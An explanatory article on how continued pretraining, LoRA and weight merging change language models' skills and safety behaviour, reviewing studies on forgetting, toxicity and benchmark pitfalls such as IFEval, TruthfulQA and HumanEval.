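# How continued pretraining, LoRA and model merging change a language model's abilities and safety

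## The three ways of adapting a model and how their effects are measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so people who need one for a particular language, profession or task usually adapt an existing model. They can train it further on raw text, which is called continued pretraining. They can keep its weights fixed and train a small add-on, most often with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). They can also merge several trained models by doing arithmetic on their weights.

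All three methods can add a skill, but they can also damage something the model could do before, such as recalling general knowledge or refusing harmful requests. The size of these gains and losses depends on the starting model, the method and, more than one might expect, the test used to measure them.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from September 2025, reports that the leading models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens and that some have more than a trillion weights. The result is a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions, since both are plausible continuations.

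Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on requests paired with good replies, and often on ratings of its own replies. The result is called an instruction-tuned model or chat model. This training uses far less data than pretraining and usually also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. A base model, which hasn't had this training, therefore has few refusals that adaptation could remove. Adapting a chat model changes the same weights that its conversational style and refusals depend on.

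### Continued pretraining and full fine-tuning

Continued pretraining trains an already pretrained model further on next-token prediction, using raw text from a new domain or language. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) describes an early example, OpenAI's code model Codex. The researchers took models from the GPT-3 family and trained them on 100 billion tokens drawn from 159 gigabytes of public Python files. Codex solved 28.8% of the programming problems in their test on the first try, while GPT-3 solved none. To their surprise, starting from GPT-3 gave no better final result than starting from an untrained network, though it got there faster. They suspected that there was so much new data that the earlier training no longer affected the final result.

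Continued pretraining differs most from instruction tuning in the amount of data. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) ran both on code and mathematics in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Their continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens in each domain. Their instruction sets held 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, roughly 200 to 270 times less, although they trained on those sets several times.

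"Continued pretraining" describes the data and the training goal, but not which weights may change. Developers most often do it with full fine-tuning, where every weight may change, but they can also use LoRA. Biderman and colleagues did it both ways.

The main drawback of full fine-tuning is how much memory it needs. For each weight, the computer must also hold a gradient (the direction in which to nudge that weight) and running averages that the training algorithm keeps, often at higher numerical precision than the weight itself. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes ten times as many processors as running the model. Each adapted version must also be stored as a complete model, which takes 350 gigabytes for GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights.

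### LoRA

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from a guess about what fine-tuning does. They supposed that adapting a model to one task shifts each weight matrix in only a few independent directions, so that training a full-size matrix of changes is wasteful. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product serves as the change:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

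If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is called the rank. The constant α scales the change. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the original. Together, the trained B and A are called the adapter.

Biderman and colleagues give 4096 by 4096 as a matrix size for a model with 7 billion weights. A matrix of that size holds 16,777,216 numbers. The size of LoRA's matrices B and A is proportional to the rank. At rank 16, they hold 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the number in the full matrix.

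LoRA can change every entry of the matrix, because the product BA is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix, even though B and A together have only 0.78% as many entries. A small file can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal. The rank restricts the pattern of the change, since each column of BA has to be a mixture of the same 16 columns of B.

Papers set the scaling factor α/r differently, which matters when comparing their results. Thinking Machines Lab fixed α at 32 and found that dividing by r keeps the best learning rate, the size of each training step, nearly the same across ranks. Biderman and colleagues set α to twice the rank. At rank 16, both conventions multiply BA by 2. At rank 256, the first multiplies it by 1/8 and the second still multiplies it by 2, a sixteenfold difference.

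LoRA saves some computation. For a square matrix with N rows, full fine-tuning needs about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to run the layer, N² to pass the error signal back through it, and N² to work out the gradient of the weights. LoRA skips the last part and adds 6Nr for the two thin matrices. For N = 4096 and r = 16 the total comes to 67% of the full cost, in line with Thinking Machines Lab's figure of slightly more than two thirds. (The count leaves out the attention computation, which grows with the length of the text.)

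The savings in memory and storage are much larger. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With rank 4 and adapters on only two kinds of attention matrix, the storage for each adapted version fell from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing the original model and one hundred adapters therefore takes about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for one hundred full copies. Practitioners later began putting adapters on all the layers, which makes the adapters larger but still small compared with the model.

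A user can keep the adapter as a separate file or compute W' once and store that. With W' stored, the model runs exactly as fast as the original, and subtracting the same product from W' restores W. Papers often call computing W' merging too, although it joins an adapter to the model it was trained on and does not combine two models.

### Merging

Merging needs no further training once the ingredients exist. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted the weights of a starting model from the weights of the same model after fine-tuning. They called the result a task vector; "weight difference" is plainer. Adding several weight differences to the starting model gives a merged model:

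$$\text{merged} = \text{base} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\text{expert}_i - \text{base})$$

"Base" in this formula means the shared starting model, which may itself be a chat model. Each expert is a fine-tuned version of this model, and λ (lambda) sets how much of that expert's change to add. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the formula in this general form, with a separate λ for each expert. Ilharco and colleagues chose their λ values by testing several on data held back from training.

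One weight is enough to see how it works. Suppose its value is 1.0 in the base, 1.4 in a first expert and 0.7 in a second. The differences are +0.4 and −0.3. With λ = 0.5 for both, the merged weight is

1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 1.05.

That is also the average of 1.4 and 0.7. The merged weight is close to its base value because the two changes have opposite signs and nearly cancel. If both experts needed their changes, the merged value works well for neither. Increasing λ doesn't fix this. With λ = 1 for both, the result is 1.1, which is still far from 1.4 and on the wrong side of the base value for the second expert. If the second expert's value had been 0.6, any equal pair of λs would have given exactly 1.0. When only one expert has changed a weight, there is nothing to cancel, and merging only scales that change down.

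Whether merging works therefore depends on how often such conflicts fall on weights that matter. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a general pattern in which changes to complementary parts of the network are preserved when added, while overlapping changes in opposite directions degrade the merged model on all the tasks. Ilharco and colleagues merged image classifiers whose weight differences were nearly at right angles to one another, so little cancelled out. Merged pairs kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and a single model built from all eight specialists kept 91.2%. Methods such as TIES and DARE drop some of the weight differences before adding the rest, and SLERP blends models along an arc instead of a straight line.

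The experts must also share an architecture and, in practice, a starting point. Song and Zheng explain why. The hidden units of a network can stand in any order without changing what the network computes, so two models trained separately will have put unrelated units in the same position, and averaging them mixes things that have nothing to do with each other. Descendants of one model keep its order. They also tend to stay close to it, which limits the damage. Under standard smoothness assumptions, the loss (prediction error) of the average of two models exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most

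$$\frac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2,$$

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights and L measures how sharply the loss can curve. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the possible damage. This is a ceiling, and actual damage may be much smaller.

A weight difference can affect a model's behaviour as well as its skills. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, on toxic internet comments, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Carelessly adding a weight difference can presumably remove desirable behaviour in a similar way.

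The arithmetic takes little compute, and the merged model needs no more compute to run than one of the models combined in it. Most of the effort goes into testing candidate values of λ, so the quality of the merged model depends on how well those tests identify good values.

### What the standard tests ask

HumanEval measures programming. Chen and colleagues wrote its 164 problems by hand so that solutions would not already be in the training data. Each gives the opening line of a Python function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the body, and a computer runs it against unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average. The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every test. With n attempts at a problem, of which c are correct, the estimate is

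$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over the problems. For k = 1 this is just c/n. Even so, two pass@1 figures may come from different procedures. Biderman and colleagues drew 50 attempts per problem with some randomness, while *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) takes a single attempt with none.

Some wrong programs pass HumanEval's seven or eight unit tests per problem. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, which keeps the problems and adds automatically generated tests, about 764 per problem by the count in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*. The added tests exposed a significant amount of wrong code that the original tests had accepted. HumanEval is also so small that one problem is worth 0.6 points, so a three-point drop after adaptation is a net loss of about five problems.

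GSM8K tests models on arithmetic word problems. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) paid people to write 8,500 school-level problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and set aside about a thousand of them for testing. A typical problem asks how many cookies each of 16 people gets from four batches of two dozen. The model may write out its working, but the score depends only on the final number, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct, as Cobbe and colleagues noted.

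Many papers measure instruction following with IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. To avoid needing human raters or a second model, they used only instructions that a short program can check, such as writing more than 400 words, using no commas or answering in JSON (a structured data format). The 541 prompts each contain one to three instructions, drawn from 25 kinds. A paper may report the share of instructions the model followed or the share of prompts in which it followed all of them. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% on the first measure and 76.9% on the second.

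IFEval does not check the quality of a reply, so an essay of 400 meaningless words passes its length check. IFEval's list of instructions is also short enough for developers to train models specifically to follow it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints and did worse on new ones. It proposed an alternative test, IFBench, with kinds of constraint that IFEval lacks. According to *LIFT* (2026), which compares a range of such tests, both IFEval and IFBench check only style, not content.

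For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They kept many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong. The best model they tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, against 94% for a person. Larger models did worse, apparently because they had learned human errors more thoroughly. But the TruthfulQA team's 2025 post *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that chat models score well above base models of similar general ability.

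In TruthfulQA's original format, the model writes a sentence, and a person or a trained judge model marks it true or false. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore scored informativeness as well. Many later papers use a multiple-choice version, in which the answer options can give away the correct answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The TruthfulQA team responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer, and found that models scored about the same on both versions, which suggests they had not exploited the flaw much.

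The new version is also flawed, because an answer's surface features can help reveal whether it is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier that uses six such features, including length and number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The clearest reason is that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones, according to the paper's project page. This doesn't prove that models use the shortcut. But adaptation often changes a model's style, and a model that has only become more likely to choose answers beginning with "No" could score higher without becoming more truthful.

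In a refusal test, the researcher sends the model a list of harmful requests, and a second model, the judge, labels each reply. The harmfulness rate is the share of requests that received a reply the judge labeled harmful. This rate is only as reliable as the judge, which is why Zhou and colleagues avoided judge models in IFEval. Even with a perfect judge, a low rate is hard to interpret without also testing the model on ordinary requests, because a model that refuses everything, or that produces only gibberish after adaptation, has a harmfulness rate of zero.

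### What a falling score can mean

Adaptation can overwrite some of a model's knowledge and so lower its score on one of these tests. But a lower score has two other possible explanations, which need to be ruled out before concluding that the knowledge is gone.

A model may give correct answers in a form the scoring program does not accept. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports this problem on HumanEval. Several models wrote working code with stray Unicode characters in it, and Python rejected the files until the evaluators removed the characters. A similar problem occurs on IFEval. If the instruction is to end an email with a given sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, a strict check fails the reply because of the asterisks. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, which ignores such marks and also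 tries the reply without its first or last line. This raised GPT-4's score by 2.4 points and that of PaLM 2 S, a Google model, by 3.9, but it also passed some replies that had broken the rule.

The other explanation is that the knowledge remains but has become harder to elicit. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred, using the same weights, so a single attempt revealed less than half of what the model could do. Lin and colleagues changed GPT-3's truthfulness significantly just by rewording the text before the question. Writing out steps can matter even more. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights to give only the final answer, it scored 5.2% on GSM8K, against 20.6% for the same model trained to show its working. Adaptation on data full of short answers could plausibly produce a similar drop without erasing any knowledge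 of arithmetic.

Researchers can test for both by cleaning the output and scoring it again, sampling more answers, or putting worked examples in the prompt. If the score recovers, the model still had the knowledge. If it doesn't, it becomes more likely that the model lost the knowledge, but this isn't proof, because an untried prompt might still work. Lin and colleagues made a similar point in 2021, writing that it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model really "knows" an answer.

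Some studies avoid the format problem by not asking the model to write anything. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. Formatting errors can't affect such a score, although lucky guesses inflate it unless the score is corrected for them. But these tests don't measure whether the model would still write the right answer when a user asked, and a model may keep its score while its written replies get worse.

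## A chat model trained further on Chinese text

*Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models* (Li and Lee, January 2024) found such a gap between multiple-choice scores and written replies. Li and Lee trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a chat model with 7 billion weights that Meta released in 2023, on one billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from websites and news pages. This took only about 250 updates of 4 million tokens each. The raw text did not reinforce the chat behaviour that Meta had trained into the model.

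Before this training, the model could read Chinese questions but almost always answered them in English. When asked in Chinese about Mexico City, it wrote an English overview of the city's history and population. After the training, it answered in Chinese, but then repeated nearly the same sentence about a historic city with rich cultural resources until the reply ended.

### Training all the weights

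Li and Lee first ran full fine-tuning, which barely changed the model's knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, rose from 46.6% to 49.1%. Scores on two English tests of school science and common sense fell by 1.6 points and 1.0 point. (Li and Lee's table shows most of their adapted models slightly below the original on these two tests, although their text says almost all of them beat it.) On a Chinese exam where guessing would earn about 25%, the score rose from 32.9% to 33.4%. The training had taught the model to answer in Chinese but had added little of the knowledge that Chinese exams test.

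The other tests showed larger changes. The model's score fell from 44.6 to 40.2 on a version of English TruthfulQA that measures how much probability it gives to the true answers. To measure toxicity, Li and Lee prompted the model with hateful and benign statements about 13 minority groups and used a classifier to label the replies. The share of toxic replies rose from 0.22% to 5.74% on Chinese prompts but barely changed on English ones, from 0.03% to 0.05%.

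The model became more repetitive. The share of four-token sequences in the prompt and reply that duplicated another one rose from 0.103 to 0.552 on Chinese prompts and from 0.080 to 0.137 on English ones. The share in the Chinese training text was only 0.141, so the model had not simply copied the repetition from its data.

The base model is a likelier source. Llama-2-7b, which never had chat training, scored 0.796 on the same Chinese repetition test, 24.8% on Chinese toxicity and 39.0 on English TruthfulQA. Against those scores, training on Chinese text undid about four fifths of chat training's gain on TruthfulQA, two thirds of its gain on repetition and a little under a quarter of its gain on toxicity. These fractions are rough, partly because Li and Lee prompted the base model without the chat-format markers that identify a user's message.

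### The same adapter at two learning rates

Li and Lee then tried to prevent the damage by limiting what could change. In six runs they froze the first or last ten layers, or some combination of the attention modules (which move information between tokens) and the feed-forward modules (which process each token separately). In others they trained LoRA or (IA)³, which only multiplies some of the model's internal signals by learned factors. Their LoRA adapter had rank 8 and covered two attention matrices per layer, for a total of 4.2 million trainable parameters, or 0.06% of the model's size. (IA)³ had about a seventh as many.

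They ran both small methods at the full run's learning rate, 0.00003, and at ten times that rate. The table orders all the versions by how often they answered Chinese prompts in Chinese.

| Version | Replies in Chinese | Repetition | Toxic replies | English TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 1.0% | 0.103 | 0.22% | 44.6 |
| (IA)³, low rate | 1.1% | 0.109 | 0.17% | 44.2 |
| (IA)³, high rate | 4.1% | 0.143 | 0.11% | 43.0 |
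| LoRA, low rate | 28.9% | 0.244 | 0.79% | 43.6 |
| Attention frozen | 58.5% | 0.401 | 3.15% | 41.6 |
| Only feed-forward trained | 58.6% | 0.409 | 3.39% | 41.3 |
| Only attention trained | 62.0% | 0.441 | 3.27% | 40.8 |
| Feed-forward frozen | 63.8% | 0.443 | 3.31% | 40.9 |
| Last ten layers frozen | 76.3% | 0.524 | 4.69% | 40.4 |
| All weights trained | 83.5% | 0.552 | 5.74% | 40.2 |
| First ten layers frozen | 89.2% | 0.599 | 7.12% | 41.7 |
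| LoRA, high rate | 90.9% | 0.621 | 7.97% | 42.5 |

*Repetition and toxicity are for Chinese prompts.*

At the low learning rate, LoRA kept most of the model's truthfulness and toxicity stayed under 1%, but the model still answered most Chinese prompts in English. At the high learning rate, it answered in Chinese more often than the fully trained model, but it was also more toxic and more repetitive. Both runs froze the original weights and used the same adapter size, adapter position and training data, so freezing the weights alone did not protect the model's behaviour.

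Li and Lee tested only two learning rates, which is too few to show that a model must lose safety to learn Chinese. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on other tasks in which a lower rate improved both the new skill and the retention of old ones. A rate between Li and Lee's two might have given a better combination of Chinese ability and safety than either.

### Whether the loss follows the distance moved

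In the table, the loss seems to depend on how much the model's behaviour changed, regardless of the method. Across the eleven adapted models, repetition rises in the same order as the share of Chinese replies. Toxicity rises in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean identical order).

Some of that agreement could arise simply because the model answers in Chinese more often. If its English replies remain safe and its Chinese replies are toxic at a fixed rate, more Chinese replies will mean more toxic ones. As a rough check, dividing the toxic share by the Chinese share gives 2.7 toxic replies per hundred Chinese ones for LoRA at the low learning rate, 6.9 for full fine-tuning and 8.8 for LoRA at the high learning rate. A fixed rate would have given the same number each time, so the Chinese replies themselves probably became more toxic too. This calculation assumes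 that the models answered in Chinese as often on the toxicity prompts as on the TED talk sentences Li and Lee used to measure output language.

English TruthfulQA fits the idea less well, as its rank correlation with the share of Chinese replies is only about 0.54. LoRA at the high rate scored 42.5, better than full fine-tuning's 40.2, although it had moved further towards Chinese. With 817 questions, a gap of two points could be partly noise. Still, LoRA may have protected the model's English behaviour somewhat, but not its Chinese behaviour.

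Later research on forgetting in general is also divided. *RL's Razor* (2025) measured how far a fine-tuned model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from those of the starting model. This distance predicted forgetting well, and the training algorithm made no further difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between the same kind of distance and the drop in performance on other tasks, and some models that moved further did not forget more.

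How far the weights move during training also seems to matter. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, trained the base model Llama 2 7B on Basque. After 1,000 updates, the weights had moved 15 times as far with Basque alone as with a mixture containing 20% English. On a test of inferring a simple rule from examples, such as picking the largest number in a list, the original model scored 44.7%. The Basque-only model scored 20.1%, while the one trained on the mixture scored 43.4% and also did better on Basque exams. LoRA on Basque alone moved the weights even less. It preserved the rule-inference skill well but hardly improved the exam results.

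The best evidence that distance is not everything comes from Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*. They repeated the basic situation with a newer chat model, OLMo 2 Instruct, training it on 200 million tokens of raw text in each of five languages, including Nepali, Hausa and Igbo. They compared several ways of restricting the updates. For the version with 7 billion weights, the averages were:

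| Version | Instruction following (IFEval) | Safety tests | Translation into the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 67.5 | 85.1 | 20.1 |
| All weights trained | 45.6 | 79.7 | 30.7 |
| AdaLoRA (a LoRA variant) | 66.9 | 82.4 | 19.9 |
| Half the columns frozen at random | 60.8 | 83.5 | 30.2 |
| Most important half frozen | 66.9 | 85.0 | 31.0 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues ran 500 examples of the model's original instruction data through it to find the important columns, those with weights that were both large and heavily used. They froze those columns in each weight matrix and trained the rest. The model learned the new languages as well as with full fine-tuning and lost almost none of its safety score. Freezing the same number of columns at random worked less well, so the choice of columns mattered as well as the number. AdaLoRA mostly preserved the old behaviour by learning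 little, much like Li and Lee's LoRA at the low learning rate.

*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026), a mathematical analysis of a much smaller network, reached a compatible result. It found that low rank alone does not prevent forgetting, because the direction of the change relative to what the network has already learned matters just as much. Together, these studies support a weaker version of the idea. A model that changes less usually forgets less, but two models that learn the same amount can forget very different amounts.

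Li and Lee tested only one small model, now more than three years old, and one new language. They used Google Translate to translate the truthfulness and toxicity tests into Chinese, and to translate the Chinese replies back into English for an English-only classifier. Errors in either direction could change the toxicity figures. Their LoRA covered only two matrices in each layer, whereas many later adapters cover all the main weight matrices, so the result is weak evidence about those. The OLMo experiment makes the main finding more credible, since full fine-tuning on raw text again damaged instruction following and safety.

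### The Hungarian models

*Made in Hungary* (Osváth, Molnár and colleagues, September 2026) seems at first to contradict this. It reports new tests of three chat models that Hungarian teams had trained further on raw text. Two are PULI models, which their developers built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The third is Racka, which Csibi, Gortka and colleagues (2026), in *Racka*, built from the reasoning model Qwen3-4B by training a rank-64 LoRA adapter on all linear layers, using 160 billion tokens.

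The next table gives scores on Hungarian tests before and after continued pretraining. Higher scores are better, including for toxicity and bias. Racka was tested with its written reasoning switched off.

| Test | Llama 3.1 to PULI | Qwen2.5 to PULI | Qwen3 to Racka |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 20.6 → 54.4 | 37.9 → 21.7 | 30.4 → 16.5 |
| Toxicity | 92.2 → 94.4 | 96.0 → 98.8 | 90.8 → 60.6 |
| Bias | 89.2 → 93.3 | 88.6 → 90.0 | 76.1 → 62.0 |
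| MMLU | 34.2 → 19.8 | 48.5 → 4.7 | 37.1 → 42.0 |
| Following the prompt | 55.8 → 38.2 | 56.2 → 2.6 | 70.0 → 39.2 |
| Relevance of answers | 65.4 → 44.0 | 27.2 → 1.2 | 47.0 → 35.8 |

The Llama-based PULI model improved on truthfulness, toxicity and bias but got worse at MMLU, following prompts and staying on topic. All three models in the table started out as chat models, as Li and Lee's did, so the improvements can't be explained by starting from a base model, which has little safety behaviour to lose. Osváth and colleagues call the Llama-based intermediate model PULI Base, which misleadingly suggests that it started from a base model.

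Osváth and colleagues warn that the toxicity and bias tests both give high scores to empty, repetitive and off-topic replies. They filtered out the empty and repetitive ones, but off-topic replies remained. The Qwen-based PULI model, for example, had the best toxicity score of all the models tested, yet scored 1.2 out of 100 for relevance and zero for summarisation. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes the same effect in an untuned model that looked safe because it could not write fluent Hausa. For the Llama-based model, the improvements in its toxicity and bias scores were about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

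Its 34-point gain on TruthfulQA is too large to be chance, but it may not reflect greater truthfulness. The original Llama 3.1 scored 20.6 on this Hungarian TruthfulQA and 53.5 on another Hungarian version, so its low starting score is probably due partly to the test's format. The finished PULI chat model, which had further instruction training, scored 9 points higher than the original on the first version and 9 points lower on the second, so whether the adaptation helped or hurt truthfulness depends on which version is more trustworthy.

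The starting model can also change the direction of the effect. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) adapted two chat models to seven languages with the same procedure. TruthfulQA scores in the new languages rose for Qwen2.5 and fell by 14 points for Llama 3.1. Both models improved on two toxicity tests, but those tests compare the probabilities of harmful and benign sentences, not written replies. Li and Lee's model, by contrast, began with almost no toxic replies, so its toxicity could rise much more than it could fall.

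Racka's results match those of Li and Lee's LoRA run at the high learning rate. Its toxicity score fell by 30 points, and with written reasoning on, it fell from 90.2 to 9.0. Csibi and colleagues had used LoRA, citing Li and Lee as evidence that it inherently helps to prevent forgetting, and had added English, German and code to the training text for the same purpose, but these measures were not enough. Osváth and colleagues point out that Li and Lee found only a relative benefit from LoRA, and that even this benefit disappeared for toxicity at the high learning rate. They could not tell how much of Racka's decline came from LoRA, the data or the lack of instruction training afterwards, because nobody had trained versions that differed in only one of these.

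The way Csibi and colleagues tested Racka hid much of the damage. On a set of translated tests, they reported average scores of 45.3 for the original model and 45.4 for Racka. Most of those tests compared the probabilities of fixed answers, which gave the models no chance to reason first. When Osváth and colleagues let both models write out their reasoning, the original scored almost 16 points higher than Racka.

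### Repairing the model afterwards

The PULI developers followed continued pretraining with instruction tuning, which restored much of the lost performance in Hungarian. The Qwen-based model's score on Hungarian MMLU rose from 4.7 to 59.6, above the 48.5 of the model they had started from. About 45,000 instruction examples could hardly have taught it that much exam knowledge, so the score of 4.7, far below what random guessing would score, must mostly have reflected a failure to answer in the required format.

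The repair was less complete in English. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the two finished PULI models scored only 2 to 3 points below their starting models. They scored 18 and 25 points below on IFEval, and 34 and 46 points below on HumanEval. This is close to the pattern Li and Lee found, in which multiple-choice knowledge remained but written behaviour got worse.

Starting from a base model avoids erasing safety training, but developers then have to add it themselves. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes Polish models built this way with about 150 billion tokens of text. The version based on Llama 3.1 8B had a harmfulness rate of 80.0% after continued pretraining and 78.6% after instruction tuning. Training on human preferences between pairs of replies, with many safety-related prompts, lowered the rate to 0.8%, compared with 19.7%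 for Meta's own chat version. It also raised the share of harmless requests the Polish model refused from 1.2% to 5.3%. Another option is to add the chat behaviour back by weight arithmetic.

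## Code and mathematics models built by continued pretraining

Li and Lee trained a chat model on one billion tokens of new text. The code model Qwen2.5-Coder had about 5,500 times as much continued pretraining, yet its average scores on general knowledge fell only slightly. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compares nearly 30 adapted models with the models they came from, question by question rather than by average score. Most of the adaptations were instruction tuning or training on written-out reasoning. The continued-pretraining cases were Qwen2.5-Coder, in four sizes, and Qwen2.5-Math.

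### What went into the two specialists

The Chinese company Alibaba built a code model and a mathematics model from Qwen2.5, a family of base models. Qwen2.5 was first pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, according to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025). To make Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba continued pretraining on over one trillion tokens of mathematical text, some of it written by an earlier Qwen model, according to *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024).

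Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* that they trained the code model on about 5.5 trillion tokens, of which roughly 70% was code, 20% general text and 10% mathematics. They took the general text from Qwen2.5's own pretraining data and included it to preserve general abilities.

They chose this mixture by experiment. A version with 7 billion weights scored 42.8% on MMLU and 23.8% on GSM8K when trained only on code, and 62.9% and 64.5% when trained on the 70/20/10 mixture. The mixture lowered its scores on coding tests by only 1.5 to 2 points. Elhady and colleagues got a similar benefit from adding 20% English to their Basque data.

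### Counting losses and gains separately

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. After adaptation, it gets ten of those wrong but gets ten others right that it used to miss. Its score is still 70%, so comparing averages would show no forgetting. The forgetting still matters because, as Harmon and colleagues put it, knowing one US president doesn't compensate for forgetting another.

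They therefore count two kinds of change:

- Forgetting is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly before training and wrongly after it.
- Backward transfer is the share that it answered wrongly before and correctly after.

The change in the average score equals backward transfer minus forgetting. In the example above, it is zero even though a fifth of the answers changed. Neither count proves that the weights lost or gained knowledge.

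### Correcting for lucky guesses

Most of the tests are multiple-choice, so some apparent forgetting is only a lucky guess followed by an unlucky one. The correction starts from a simple assumption, that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. A random pick is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right. If the model's accuracy is a, all of its wrong answers (a share of 1 − a) are failed guesses, and the share of lucky ones must be

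$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}.$$

For a lucky guess to look like forgetting, the model must also get the question wrong after training. Harmon and colleagues multiply the two shares and subtract the product from the raw count F:

$$F_{\text{adjusted}} = \max\left(F-\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}),\;0\right)$$

For example, accuracy on a four-option test might fall from 80% to 70%, with raw forgetting of 10%. Before training, the model got 20% wrong, so it guessed another 20/3 = 6.7% correctly. After training, it gets 30% wrong. Chance explains 6.7% × 0.3 = 2 points of the raw forgetting, which leaves 8%. The paper's text gives about 6%, but its formula gives 8%. The correction for backward transfer subtracts the same amount.

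This correction is probably too small. It assumes that the model later fails 30% of the questions it had guessed before, the same rate as for any other question. The model will often still have to guess at them, and a guess among four options fails 75% of the time. In the example, chance could then explain as much as 5 points.

The same flaw means that even an unchanged model can appear to forget. If it knows 60% of the answers and guesses afresh at the rest each time, the formula gives 4.5% forgetting. Real models seem to guess less randomly. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model that apparently changed very little in training, showed 1.3%. Harmon and colleagues also ran each test at least three times and tried a stricter count that included only questions on which two runs agreed both before and after training. This should remove most lucky guesses, and the overall pattern stayed the same.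 Small differences in the results below may still be noise.

### What the models lost

The tests cover nearly 100 subject areas, which Harmon and colleagues grouped into categories. None of the tests involves writing a program, so they measure what Qwen2.5-Coder lost but not how much it improved at coding. The table gives adjusted forgetting as a percentage of all questions. B stands for billions of weights.

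| Category | Coder 3B | Coder 7B | Coder 14B | Coder 32B | Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 11.9 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 13.6 |
| Culture | 11.7 | 10.9 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 17.8 |
| Logic | 5.7 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| General knowledge | 5.6 | 6.0 | 13.7 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Language | 5.9 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 11.3 |
| Liberal arts | 6.4 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| Mathematics (multiple-choice) | 3.8 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
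| Science and technology | 4.0 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 14.4 |
| **Overall forgetting** | 6.8 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 12.9 |
| **Overall backward transfer** | 5.1 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Known before training | 50.9 | 60.4 | 71.8 | 74.6 | 60.4 |
| Forgetting as a share of what was known | 13% | 13% | 11% | 9% | 21% |

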